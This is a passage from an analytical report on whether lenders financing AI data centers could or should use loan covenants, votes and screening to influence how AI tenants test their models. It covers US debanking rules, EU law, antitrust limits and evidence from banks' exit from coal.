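If nobody refinanced the loan, the lenders could foreclose on the building. Galaxy's lenders seek the usual non-disturbance agreement with CoreWeave, which probably wouldn't stop them from evicting a tenant that had broken its lease. But foreclosure is a long legal process, and unless the lenders evicted the tenant, it would only make them its landlord. Mayer Brown notes that lenders often also have the right to replace a failing data-center operator, but changing who runs the cooling system wouldn't change how the tenant tests its AI.

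Ending the lease would stop the rent that repays the loan, which is why Galaxy's borrower needs the lenders' written consent to end CoreWeave's lease.

In the hypothetical $1 billion loan used earlier, a careless tenant raised the lender's expected loss by $4 million. Suppose that ending the lease carried a one-in-ten chance that no replacement tenant would arrive in time, and that the lender would then lose 40% of the debt. The expected loss would be 0.10 × 0.40 × $1 billion, or $40 million. A lender that considered only its own money would therefore waive the breach.

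Loan prices after Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico give some idea of how nervous lenders are about losing rent. The Financial Times reported afterward that the project's $18 billion of loans were quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is a paper loss of $1.6 billion to $2 billion. Lenders were becoming warier of AI debt in general at the time, so the notice may explain only part of the loss.

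A guarantee makes a waiver even more likely, because the lender faces little risk while the lease continues. At the Fluidstack sites, ending the lease to punish a tenant that was paying on time could mean losing Google's support.

The threat to end the lease is more believable when computing power is scarce. CoreWeave charges more than $40 million per megawatt a year on short contracts, about twice its rate on longer ones, which suggests customers are desperate for capacity. If a landlord could replace its tenant quickly and at a higher rent, the lenders might welcome the end of the lease. But they would then be acting because rents had risen, and they would have the same reason to remove a careful tenant that gave them an excuse.

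### How lenders vote

A large loan usually has several lenders, and most decisions need a majority by share of the loan. Under Galaxy's loan, lenders holding more than 50% of the debt and unpaid commitments must agree before the agent demands early repayment. The same majority can waive most breaches. If there are three or more unrelated lenders, at least two must agree, even if one holds a majority.

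If ten unrelated banks hold equal shares of the loan, any six of them can demand repayment or forgive the breach. If they split five against five, they can do neither, and the breach remains outstanding.

That deadlock gives minority lenders far more power over a tenant's conduct before the building opens than after. During construction, an unwaived default blocks the next payment to the borrower, so five banks that care about conduct can stop the funding by refusing to waive it. After completion, there is no payment left to block, and the loan continues unless a sixth bank votes to act.

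Some changes need more than a majority. Every affected lender must agree to a lower interest rate or a later payment date, and every lender must agree to release substantially all the collateral. If the loan had a margin ratchet, waiving an increase would arguably lower the rate, so any affected lender could block the waiver, and this penalty might be the hardest to waive even though it is the weakest.

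Someone also has to report the default. The agent that administers Galaxy's loan has no duty to look for defaults, and under the contract it is considered unaware of one until it receives a written "Notice of Default." A bank that read about a tenant's misconduct in the newspaper would have to send that notice itself, and the other banks might resent it.

The Hubbard banks expect bondholders to replace them, which would make agreement harder because the bondholders may be hundreds of funds that have never spoken to one another. Bond contracts commonly let holders of 25% of the debt demand early repayment after a default, but let a majority cancel the demand.

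### How often lenders enforce such terms

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often lenders have called a default, or even stopped a payment, because a borrower broke environmental or social terms. Members of the Equator Principles must report how many projects they finance in each category, but not how many borrowers broke a covenant or what the bank did next.

This doesn't show that the terms are useless. The rules favor fixing problems quietly, and a borrower that cleaned up a polluted stream after a call from its bank would leave no public record of enforcement. But Yaqub and colleagues, who advise on these contracts, give some reason for doubt. They observed that banks and developers can be ambivalent about the details of the principles once the bank has paid out the loan. They also considered separate environmental defaults unnecessary, because breaking an ordinary covenant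 already gives lenders the right to act. If lenders rarely act, a lack of rights is probably not the reason.

Sustainability-linked loans also provide little evidence of whether lenders would stop a payment or call a default. A ratchet changes the interest rate automatically when the borrower misses a target, so lenders don't have to decide to penalize the borrower.

Lenders are often flexible even about financial terms. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's lenders amended their test of income from the OpenAI contract so that new money from the owners would count. CoreWeave had not reported a breach. Under a similar provision in Galaxy's loan, if the project fails its 1.40 test, its parent can put in enough cash to pass, and can do so up to three times over the life of the loan.

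Owners can't use cash in the same way to cure a tenant's careless release of a model. Lenders would have to accept a promise to do better or use a remedy that might cost them money. By then, most would have no further payments to withhold.

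## May a lender judge a tenant's lawful conduct, and must it?

The law usually lets a lender refuse a loan or insist on conditions before it signs. But since 2025, large American banks that turn away lawful businesses have risked trouble with their regulators, and an AI company can test its models badly and still be a lawful business.

### The American rule on reputation risk

In the 1990s, federal bank examiners began to watch for "reputation risk," the chance that bad publicity about a bank would lose it customers or revenue. Critics came to believe that examiners used it to push banks away from industries they disliked. They usually cite Operation Choke Point, a 2010s federal campaign that they say pressed banks to drop payday lenders and other lawful businesses.

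In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, issued a joint rule on reputation risk. The rule, which took effect on June 9, bars both agencies from criticizing or penalizing a bank over reputation risk, and from encouraging it to drop a customer solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular (Federal Register, 2026). Even an examiner's spoken criticism can count as a penalty, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026).

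This rule bars an examiner from telling a bank to avoid Anthropic's landlords because of bad press about Anthropic. The examiner can still ask what would happen to the loan if Anthropic lost its customers, because the rule allows examiners to consider credit risk and operational risk, including cybersecurity. But the examiner can't use those risks as a pretext for acting on the bad press.

The agencies' main argument was that examiners had never been good at predicting what would anger the public. In their analysis, formal findings that mentioned reputation did not predict which banks would fail. Some opponents pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023, and the agencies replied that depositors had lost confidence in those banks' finances. That is a good answer about bank safety, but it doesn't settle whether fear of bad publicity ever stopped a bank from financing something that would have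 hurt other people.

The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) confirms that the rule puts no duties on the banks themselves. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), a law-firm publication, interprets the rule as leaving banks free to consider their reputations in their own business decisions, provided that regulators haven't improperly pushed them. So a bank may still decline a landlord whose tenant would embarrass the bank. But supervisors can no longer ask banks to screen AI tenants on the ground that AI companies are controversial, which removes one way that such screening might have spread.

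The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state banks, dropped reputation risk from its examinations in June 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026) proposed in February to make that change binding. The rule would cover the American operations of foreign banks, such as MUFG and Société Générale, and would leave lending decisions to the bank. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The practical change may be small, because over ten years the word "reputation" appeared in only about 4.6% of the Federal Reserve's formal findings on holding companies and 2.5% of those on foreign banks.

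### Pressure on banks that refuse customers

President Trump's August 2025 executive order on fair banking goes further than the rule because it also covers choices that banks make without prompting. According to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*, the order tells regulators to find banks with policies that "require, encourage or otherwise influence" what it calls politicized or unlawful debanking. The order's definition includes refusing a customer, or giving it worse terms, because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavors for political reasons. A covenant on AI safety is a loan term, so a bank wouldn't fall outside the definition merely by lending with conditions.

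But an executive order instructs agencies and doesn't by itself make a refusal illegal. After the OCC published preliminary findings on nine large banks in December 2025, the Georgetown law professor Adam Levitin called the banks' actions "100% legal," according to Banking Dive. He argued that the OCC had found extra review of some industries but no denials. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (2025) notes that the OCC based its threat to refer banks to the Attorney General on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and religious discrimination. Refusing a loan because of a tenant's AI development would not be religious discrimination.

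The OCC's final report, in October 2026, described actual refusals, several of which Brown recounts in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (2026). PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its owners' conservative views. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned away a conservative retailer, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to its politics. None of the cases Brown describes involves an AI company. The OCC conceded that it couldn't measure how common the practice was, and not every case showed that politics had caused a denial. Banking experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the report and thought reputation risk was real.

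The report is still a useful guide to what the OCC would object to. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), it criticized policies that restricted whole industries, including coal, firearms, detention centers, tobacco and digital assets. A bank that put every large AI developer on its sensitive-industry list would be doing something similar, even if its purpose was to get a specialist's opinion on safety. The OCC also criticized banks because they "largely lacked clear and measurable standards." A know-your-tenant check with written criteria, applied to one company at a time, would be easier to defend to the OCC than a list.

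Debanking can hurt a bank even if it never loses a lawsuit, because the OCC can count it against the bank when it applies for a license or a merger, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). The Justice Department reportedly sent subpoenas to major banks in June. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, has said that he doubts the banks' own reforms will be enough and is considering more changes to the rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau joined the campaign against debanking in October, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that the bureau may run into the limits of its authority, and a $15 billion data-center loan is not consumer finance anyway. Still, a bank seeking approval for a merger might reasonably leave out a clause about AI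 incidents to avoid a dispute with regulators.

### Fair-access laws and bills

Some states have passed laws that bind the banks directly. Spencer Fane compares the three in force by mid-2026:

| State | Lenders covered | Relevance to an AI tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | Financial institutions, for all services | Protects customers from refusal over their business sector |
| Tennessee | Institutions with more than $100 billion in assets, and insurers | Excludes loans |
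| Idaho | Institutions and payment processors with more than $100 billion in assets | Protects listed activities, such as fossil fuels and firearms, but not AI |

Florida's law is the most worrying. It disallows any factor that isn't a quantitative, impartial and risk-based standard, and a tier that depends on what a committee considers "good evidence" is hard to call quantitative. The institution must also attest each year, under penalty of perjury, that it complied, so somebody at the bank would have to be confident that the tier meets the standard.

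State anti-boycott laws usually penalize companies by denying them the state's business, which can matter to a bank that sells municipal bonds. In 2021, for example, Texas restricted state contracts with companies that boycott fossil-fuel producers or discriminate against the gun industry. Business groups have challenged the Texas fossil-fuel law on free-speech grounds. Anti-boycott laws list the industries they protect, and a legislature that wanted more data centers could add AI.

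In June 2026, Congress was considering two bills. The Financial Integrity and Regulation Management Act, which committees in both chambers had approved, would codify the removal of reputation risk. The Fair Access to Banking Act, still in committee, would affect tenant screening much more because it would require banks to base decisions on an impartial, individual analysis of risk. A third proposal, drafted by Senator Thom Tillis, would set one national standard and override conflicting state laws.

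All of this protects the bank's customer, who usually isn't the tenant. At Hubbard the customer is Nexus. If a bank refused Nexus a loan because of how Anthropic tests its models, Anthropic might have no complaint, but Nexus could argue that the bank had penalized it for its own lawful business of renting out buildings. No court seems to have considered that argument.

These rules mostly don't apply to private credit funds, because the federal agencies involved supervise banks. Eagle Point could refuse to lend to a landlord over its tenant's conduct with much less regulatory risk than Morgan Stanley, though it isn't required to consider that conduct either.

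### Which screens look safe

No regulator or court is known to have ruled on a screen for AI conduct, so the ratings below are estimates.

| Ground for refusal or a condition | Reason the lender could record | Legal and political exposure in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tenant is under sanctions or got its chips illegally | The lender might break the law itself | Very low |
| A court found that the tenant broke an AI safety law | Fines or orders could affect the rent | Low |
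| The tenant won't disclose serious incidents | The lender can't estimate the risk of lawsuits | Low, if it asks every comparable tenant |
| No outsider has assessed the tenant's safety practices | Weak controls might lead to losses | Moderate, unless the lender can show the link |
| The tenant is an AI developer | The industry seems dangerous | High |
| The bank thinks nobody should build more powerful AI | Disapproval | Highest |

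The middle rows are the difficult ones, because there a lender has to connect conduct with repayment. The cost of carelessness in the hypothetical $1 billion loan depended on an invented percentage point. If a bank put such a number in a credit file to justify a refusal it wanted for other reasons, it would be creating evidence of pretext.

A guarantee further weakens the legal case for a conduct screen. Once Hubbard is complete and Google's support begins, the banks can't easily claim that Anthropic's testing threatens their money. The case is therefore weakest when the screen is meant to address harm to people outside the loan, which credit analysis doesn't cover.

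A lender that still wants to consider a tenant's conduct should probably ask questions before it refuses anyone. It could ask every tenant above a certain size the same questions, and base its criteria on laws and on promises the tenant has already published. A requirement to report break-ins looks like ordinary risk management, whereas a ban on training large models would look like a bank making AI policy.

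### Sanctions and export controls

Lenders have no general duty under American law to examine how carefully a tenant develops AI, but they do have duties concerning who the tenant is and where its chips came from.

Sanctions law is the stricter of the two. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty on an American lender that dealt with a sanctioned party, even if the lender didn't know it was doing so. The campaign against debanking doesn't change this, and the Federal Reserve's proposal lists sanctions among the laws it will continue to enforce.

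Export-control liability mostly depends on knowledge. Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may finance or service a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that a violation is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look, so a lender that avoids asking where the chips came from may still be liable.

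In October 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance for financial institutions on these rules. The bureau advised them to check new customers against lists of restricted parties, repeat the check regularly, and watch for warning signs, such as a customer that won't say who will use the goods. If an institution notices a warning sign after a payment, the bureau advised resolving it before handling more business with the same parties.

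The bureau added warnings about AI chips in May 2025. One sign of smuggling is a data center that can't show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it is supposed to receive. The guidance was mainly for companies in the chip supply chain, but a project lender's engineer already checks power and cooling, and so may be the first to notice. The bureau also warned that companies may need a license to supply chips to a foreign data center if they know a Chinese company will use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is close to a rule on tenant conduct, but it covers only a very narrow kind.

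A bank might be paying in stages for servers at a data center in Malaysia when, after the third payment, it receives good evidence that the tenant lied about who would use them. Making the fourth payment could then put the bank itself in violation of export controls. If the tenant had only run a careless safety test, the bank could choose whether to impose a draw stop, but here the law may require one. Loans for chips carry more of this risk than loans for buildings because they finance the controlled item itself, and they mostly fall outside the Equator Principles.

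Banks' duty to identify their customers' owners covers the borrower but not its tenant. In November 2026, the Treasury proposed to reduce repeat checks of the same owners while letting banks gather more information where the risk calls for it, according to EconoTimes' *OCC Supports Treasury Proposal to Reduce Repeat Bank Ownership Checks* (2026).

### What European law asks of lenders

The European Union might seem more likely to require lenders to examine a tenant. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require large companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment in their operations and supply chains. The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026, and it will now apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover.

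The directive will still cover big European banks, but it requires them to consider only their own operations, subsidiaries and suppliers, not the customers that receive their loans. When the European Commission proposed the revision, it also asked to delete a planned review of whether financial firms should have duties about their customers. So Société Générale would have no duty under the directive to examine Nexus, let alone Anthropic.

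If the same bank bought Anthropic's models to use in its own services, Anthropic would probably be one of its suppliers, and the bank might have to consider the company's effects on human rights. Oddly, the bank would then have a greater duty to examine Anthropic when buying a model to draft emails than when lending billions of euros for a data center where Anthropic trains its models.

Banking supervision comes a little closer to requiring lenders to judge a tenant's conduct. The European Banking Authority writes common standards for EU bank supervisors. Since January 2026, its guidelines on environmental, social and governance risks have required most banks to identify these risks among their borrowers and include them in lending decisions. Under the Authority's older guidelines on granting loans, banks should do something similar when they assess a borrower's credit.

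But EU banking law defines such a risk as a possible negative financial effect on the bank from these factors' impact on its borrowers or investments. A European supervisor could ask what a data-center loan would be worth if the tenant lost a huge lawsuit over a dangerous model. If the model hurt strangers but the tenant still paid its rent, the guidelines, whose detail is mostly about climate, would give the supervisor little basis to object.

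European lenders therefore have more reason than American ones to include a question about tenant conduct in their files, and less reason to fear a complaint if they do. They have no clear duty to act on the answer. The voluntary UN and OECD standards are more demanding than the binding rules.

### Agreeing on a common standard

One lender's refusal accomplishes little if another will make the loan, so lenders might want to act together. Competition law limits how much they can coordinate.

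Banks making a loan together can agree on its terms, because they couldn't make the loan otherwise. Rival lenders risk violating antitrust law when they agree about loans in general. If ten banks promised one another that none would finance a landlord whose tenant refused an outside audit, a court might treat the agreement as a group boycott. American courts condemn some boycotts outright and judge others by their effect on competition.

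A good motive is a weak defense to an antitrust claim. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers argued that they were protecting themselves from theft, but the Court objected that they had set up what amounted to a private government, with its own rules, tribunals and punishments. In 1978, the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly built structures. A group of lenders that boycotted careless AI companies would have to explain why its case was different.

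The modern cases are about climate. Texas and other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. In August 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The ruling didn't decide whether the states were right, but a bank's lawyer would still take it into account.

The EU is more welcoming to standards with a social purpose. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describe conditions under which a sustainability standard is unlikely to break the law. The process must be open, joining must be voluntary, and members must be free to adopt stricter rules of their own. The standard must also either avoid raising prices significantly or cover only a modest share of the market. The Commission counts human rights among sustainability goals, so a standard on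 AI harms might qualify.

The safest form of cooperation is a shared questionnaire. An independent body could publish the questions and a template for the answers, while each bank decided alone whether to lend and at what price. The banks shouldn't tell one another which tenants they plan to refuse. They would lose the pressure they could apply by acting together, but a tenant wouldn't have to fill out thirty different forms.

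### When a lender takes too much control

A lender that gets deeply involved in a company's decisions can become liable for the consequences. In the classic American case, the grain trader Cargill lent money to Warren, a small Minnesota grain elevator company, and also bought much of its grain. Warren collapsed owing farmers about $2 million. In 1981, the Minnesota Supreme Court held Cargill responsible for the debts because it had controlled Warren to the point where Warren was acting as its agent. The court cited, among other things, Cargill's constant recommendations, its audits and its right to enter Warren's premises. It accepted that lenders often do some of these things, but based its decision on the combination.

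Environmental law has a closer parallel. In 1990, a federal appeals court suggested that a lender might have to pay to clean up toxic waste if it was involved enough to influence how the borrower handled it. Lenders feared that the safest policy was to ask nothing. Congress responded in 1996 with a law protecting lenders that don't actually participate in management. Under it, a lender can require compliance with environmental rules, inspect the site and enforce its covenants without becoming responsible for the waste.

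No equivalent protection exists for AI. The general principle is probably similar, so a lender that receives incident notices or requires an independent audit should face little risk. A veto over model releases would be much riskier. If a bank approved a release and the model then caused a disaster, the victims would argue that the bank had made the decision, and the bank might have more money left to pay them than the developer.

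Knowledge alone carries less legal risk, but it still carries some. In many states, someone who knowingly gives a wrongdoer substantial help can share the liability. Ordinary lending rarely meets that test, but a bank that kept paying out money after reading a report of serious wrongdoing would be in a worse legal position than one that had read nothing. A law modeled on the 1996 protection would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant.

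### Should lenders police lawful conduct?

Opponents of screening have a serious argument that unelected banks shouldn't judge a tenant's lawful conduct. Banks benefit from deposit insurance and other public support, and Congress has made fair access to financial services part of the OCC's mission. If a few banks control the money an industry needs, their shared disapproval can work like a ban that no legislature passed. One commenter on the 2026 rule warned of an "economic heckler's veto," in which a powerful customer or investor who dislikes a business gets a bank to cut it off.

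Banks' past decisions also give little reason to trust their judgment of clients' conduct. Brown reports that Capital One turned away both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights organization. Bank of America tried to win back a private-prison company after President Trump returned to office, although the OCC saw little change in the underlying risk. If a bank's principles change after an election, an AI company could fail a safety screen one year and pass it the next without changing any of its tests.

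The opposing argument starts from freedom of contract. Lenders have always been able to refuse a loan, and Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely*, calls this a basic tool of risk management. Another commenter on the rule pointed out that digital-asset and fossil-fuel companies aren't a protected class with guaranteed access to banks, and the same is true of AI developers. A single refusal also doesn't amount to a ban, because the landlord can try another lender, as TikTok's landlord did in Norway.

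That last defense works only while refusals are easy to get around. The more effective lenders' screening became, the more it would need the kind of public justification that laws get.

It also matters why the conduct is lawful. If a legislature has considered a practice and decided to allow it, a bank that forbids it is overruling a public decision. But legislatures haven't made such decisions about much of AI safety. The technology changes within months, and the audits that Illinois requires don't begin until 2028. A lender that asks for an audit in 2027 is requiring something the law doesn't yet require, and it can drop the condition once the law does.

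Governments could abuse this arrangement by asking lenders to do what governments can't legally do themselves. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association against the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't coerce financial companies in order to suppress speech. If officials in that department's new AI oversight office pressured banks to drop a company because the officials disliked what its chatbot told people, that could break the same rule.

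On balance, the objection to private policing is strong when a lender refuses a loan because of what a tenant lawfully builds, but much weaker when the lender demands information or requires the tenant to keep its own published promises. A tenant that has told the public it tests dangerous models before release has little reason to complain that a bank is imposing outside moral standards by asking to see the results.

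## Would a lender's conditions change how an AI company behaves?

An AI company will accept a lender's condition when accepting it costs less than avoiding it. In late 2026, many data-center developers were struggling to borrow, so avoiding a demanding lender had become more expensive. But the largest AI companies still had other options. Studies of other industries also suggest that when lenders lend less, companies may shrink without becoming more careful.

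### What a tenant can do when a lender insists

The tenant can choose another landlord. The Information reports that cloud firms and AI companies look at many sites and go ahead with only the most promising. In November 2025, Fermi America, a developer in West Texas, announced that a prospective tenant had agreed to advance $150 million for construction. The next month, after a period of exclusive talks ended without a lease, the tenant, Amazon, withdrew the money and Fermi's share price plunged. Nothing suggests that a lender's terms caused the talks to fail, but a developer that asked such a tenant for an unusual safety clause would risk the same result.

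The landlord can also borrow elsewhere, by selling high-yield bonds or going to private credit funds. Developers and other risky borrowers had sold about $55 billion of AI-related high-yield bonds in 2026 by early autumn, according to 董. These investors bargain mostly over financial terms. CleanSpark, for example, had to pay 7.875% interest on its bonds and promise to repay some of the principal in installments.

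The biggest technology companies can build with their own funds. The five largest American cloud companies planned to spend more than $750 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. They can also borrow in their own names. By November, the largest cloud companies worldwide had issued $296 billion of corporate bonds that year, according to a Goldman Sachs figure in The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026). An investor who buys an ordinary Google bond has no lease through which to influence the company.

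AI companies can't pay for data centers with their own cash on the scale that cloud companies can. 高 reports that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 to 2030. But an AI company can rent computing power from a cloud company that paid for its own buildings, and then no project lender is involved.

We can roughly estimate what it would cost to avoid a demanding lender. In early 2026, investors in five-year, A-rated data-center bonds wanted 1.95 percentage points above a benchmark rate. By autumn they wanted 2.57 points, according to The Korea Daily. Suppose a tenant rejects a safety condition and its landlord has to borrow elsewhere at a rate that is higher by the same 0.62 points:

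**$1 billion × 0.62% = $6.2 million a year**

If the landlord passed on this $6.2 million cost, an AI company might well accept a yearly audit and a duty to report incidents so that it could avoid paying. But it wouldn't delay an important model to save that amount. OpenAI, for example, would take in $6.2 million in about an hour and a half at its forecast 2026 revenue of $36 billion.

The amount would be much larger if many lenders asked for the same thing. On the nearly $50 billion of debt that Epoch AI traced behind one build-out for Anthropic, the same increase would cost $310 million a year. That might be enough to change how a company tests its models. But lenders would have to reach similar terms separately, because competition law limits what they can agree on.

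A single lender may have more influence through speed than through price. 董 reports that Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife Investment Management, said many companies are racing to get capacity running and care less about the cost of financing. A tenant in a hurry would probably answer a lender's list of questions if that took a week and finding a new lender took two months. A lender that needed two months to review the answers would lose this advantage.

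### The credit market in late 2026

In December 2025, lenders were competing for data-center business. One borrower was seeking a loan for 150% of its construction cost, according to Bloomberg. By autumn 2026, banks were having trouble selling the loans they had made.

The largest backlog was on sites leased to Oracle. JPMorgan and MUFG had led $38 billion of loans for two of them, in Texas and Wisconsin. SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026) reports that banks had been unable to sell this debt for more than six months and were reaching their internal limits on AI lending. SnipVote publishes AI-generated summaries, so it is a weak source, but better reporting supports the general picture. According to 董, the Financial Times reported in August that banks had spent months seeking buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on Oracle sites. The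 $38 billion and the $18 billion New Mexico loan total $56 billion.

Oracle's own credit had also weakened. The rating agency S&P downgraded it in July to one step above junk. Sales of the New Mexico loan reportedly stalled, and the banks had to keep more Oracle debt than they had planned.

Banks limit how much they lend to any one company or industry, so that a single failure can't ruin them. A bank that has reached its limit has to sell or insure old loans before it can make new ones. Barclays has bought credit insurance on AI infrastructure loans, and HSBC has considered it, according to The Korea Daily, citing the Financial Times. The insurer typically covers 20% to 50% of a loan, and the premium takes 50% to 70% of the return the bank expected on that part. Banks willing to give up that much must badly want to be able to lend more.

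The market worsened in November. Democrats did well in the midterm elections, and Texas's governor-elect called for an immediate halt to data-center construction, which would be a problem for the Hubbard campus. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 6.4% in a day. ING, a Dutch bank, then put about a dozen data-center loans worth roughly $500 million up for auction, according to 中财网's *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026). The loans included a $25 million share of the New Mexico loan and debt linked to the operators Vantage and CyrusOne. Bids were due on November 19.

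The total, including Société Générale's planned sales, was as much as $800 million, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). That is less than 2% of the Oracle backlog, so the sales matter mainly as a sign of how banks feel.

Borrowing also became harder. Some neoclouds shelved bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion. American sales of bonds backed by data-center debt and mortgages were 19.9% lower in the three months to early November than a year earlier, although the year-to-date total was still slightly up.

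In October, *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) linked financing difficulties to local opposition and doubts about whether data centers are a distinct type of investment. Société Générale, MUFG and the Japanese bank SMBC, all leading lenders to Oracle's sites, had become more cautious by early autumn, according to 董. No major deal had been withdrawn by then.

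A tight market helps a lender that cares about a tenant's conduct, because the developer has fewer alternatives, but this advantage has limits. A bank that has stopped lending has no new contracts to which it can add conditions. A bank that hopes to sell its loan will want terms that buyers recognize, and an AI safety clause might deter some of them. Lenders can also ask for only a limited number of concessions in a negotiation, and in 2026 they asked for higher rates, earlier repayment and stronger leases. Nobody has reported a lender using its new bargaining power to ask how a tenant tests its models.

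### Which tenants lenders could influence

Lenders have the most influence over a company with weak credit that needs a new building. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Tenant | Ways around a demanding lender | Lender's likely influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Microsoft or Amazon | Its own cash and corporate bonds | Almost none |
| Large AI company with a strong guarantor | Other landlords, other lenders, cloud services | Some before construction ends, little afterward |
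| Large AI company without a guarantor | Cloud services, selling shares | Moderate, if it needs a new site soon |
| Neocloud with weak credit | Expensive bonds or private credit | Strong over the neocloud, weaker over its AI customers |
| Small AI company | Renting a few machines from a cloud company | None, because it isn't an anchor tenant |

Lenders' influence is poorly matched to the risks. Project lenders have very little influence over Google, which develops some of the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside funding, but many landlords and guarantors want their business.

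A lender's power over a weak developer also doesn't give it power over a strong tenant. One banker told The Information that investors who used to back inexperienced developers may now prefer safer bonds. A first-time campus developer such as Nexus may therefore have to accept almost any condition its lender sets. But if Anthropic refused the same condition in its lease, it could look for another site, and Nexus could lose its tenant. The lender could pressure Anthropic only if good sites were so scarce that Anthropic had to stay.

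### How banks left coal

The best evidence that lenders can change an industry comes from coal. Since the mid-2010s, many banks have adopted policies that limit their financing of coal mines and coal-fired power plants. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) identifies 82 such banks and covers 486 coal companies and their subsidiaries, which took out about 7,000 loans and issued about 12,900 bonds from 2005 to 2021.

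A coal company might borrow less simply because its business is declining. To separate this from the effect of the banks' policies, Green and Vallee looked at which banks each company had used from 2009 to 2013, before most of the policies existed. They then calculated the company's exposure:

**exposure = sum over all its banks of (bank's share of the company's earlier financing × strictness of the bank's policy)**

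Strictness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a standard list of coal financing a bank's policy bans. Barclays' policy scores 0.93 at its strictest, and the policy of MUFG, which also lends to CoreWeave, scores 0.14. A company that had raised half its money through each bank would have an exposure of (0.5 × 0.93) + (0.5 × 0.14), or about 0.54, when both policies were fully in force.

Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country. A company with one standard deviation more exposure (roughly a typical difference between companies) raised 20% less debt a year. They found no clear sign that it replaced the money by borrowing from other banks or selling shares. The effect was larger for small companies. In 2020, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, described the company's banking relationships as strong, but by 2023 he said it was "increasingly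 difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

The companies also changed their behavior. After 2015, a power plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to close in any given year. If two plants in a hundred would normally close each year, nearly three would close at that higher rate. Exposure didn't predict closures before 2015, which makes it more likely that the banks' policies caused the increase.

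In a draft, Green and Vallee estimated that bank exit policies had prevented about a gigaton of greenhouse-gas emissions from coal plants. The published version, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, lowers this to 0.62 gigatons from energy production. Green and Vallee had warned in the draft that their figure left out emissions from whatever replaced the coal power, which may explain part of the difference.

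The plants that stayed open also emitted less, but Green and Vallee think their owners probably ran them less rather than making them cleaner. The banks mostly made coal companies smaller, which is a success in coal's case because burning less coal does less harm.

Not every coal policy worked. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, mining that blasts away the tops of mountains to reach the coal. It compared lending before and after banks adopted the policies, which they did at different times, using loans by the 80 largest lenders to the coal industry from 2000 to 2020. The policies did not significantly reduce how often or how much banks lent to these miners, and mining didn't fall either.

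Some banks did cut their lending, especially larger ones, those under media pressure and those that operated in the affected states. The results in *Can Banks Save Mountains?* are consistent with banks announcing the policies under pressure and to look greener. A bank that promised to screen AI tenants might behave the same way, so outsiders would need to check its loans as well as its policy.

### When companies shrank but stayed dirty

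In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024) studied a broader commitment by lenders. From 2015 to 2018, 27 banks joined the Science Based Targets initiative, whose members agree to set emissions targets in line with climate science. They followed 2,216 companies in many industries from 2013 to 2018 and compared what changed after the banks joined for companies that had borrowed from these banks before 2013 and for companies that hadn't.

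Among companies with ties to the 27 banks, those with direct emissions one standard deviation higher ended up with 5.5% less total debt than similar companies without such ties. Bank debt fell by 10.4% in the smaller group for which Kacperczyk and Peydró could measure it separately. Other banks replaced only part of the lost credit, and debt from other sources didn't change significantly.

Kacperczyk and Peydró also compared different banks' decisions about the same company in the same quarter, which rules out the explanation that the company wanted to borrow less. The committed banks were less likely to join a loan to a heavy emitter, but those that joined didn't lend significantly less.

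The affected companies cut investment by about 4%, and their assets shrank by about 2%. But Kacperczyk and Peydró found no extra fall in emissions among the heavy emitters, even three years later, and those companies were no more likely to adopt formal climate targets. Their environmental ratings rose by about 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, mostly because of higher scores on the part that measures awareness of future opportunities, such as clean technology. Kacperczyk and Peydró consider this consistent with greenwashing.

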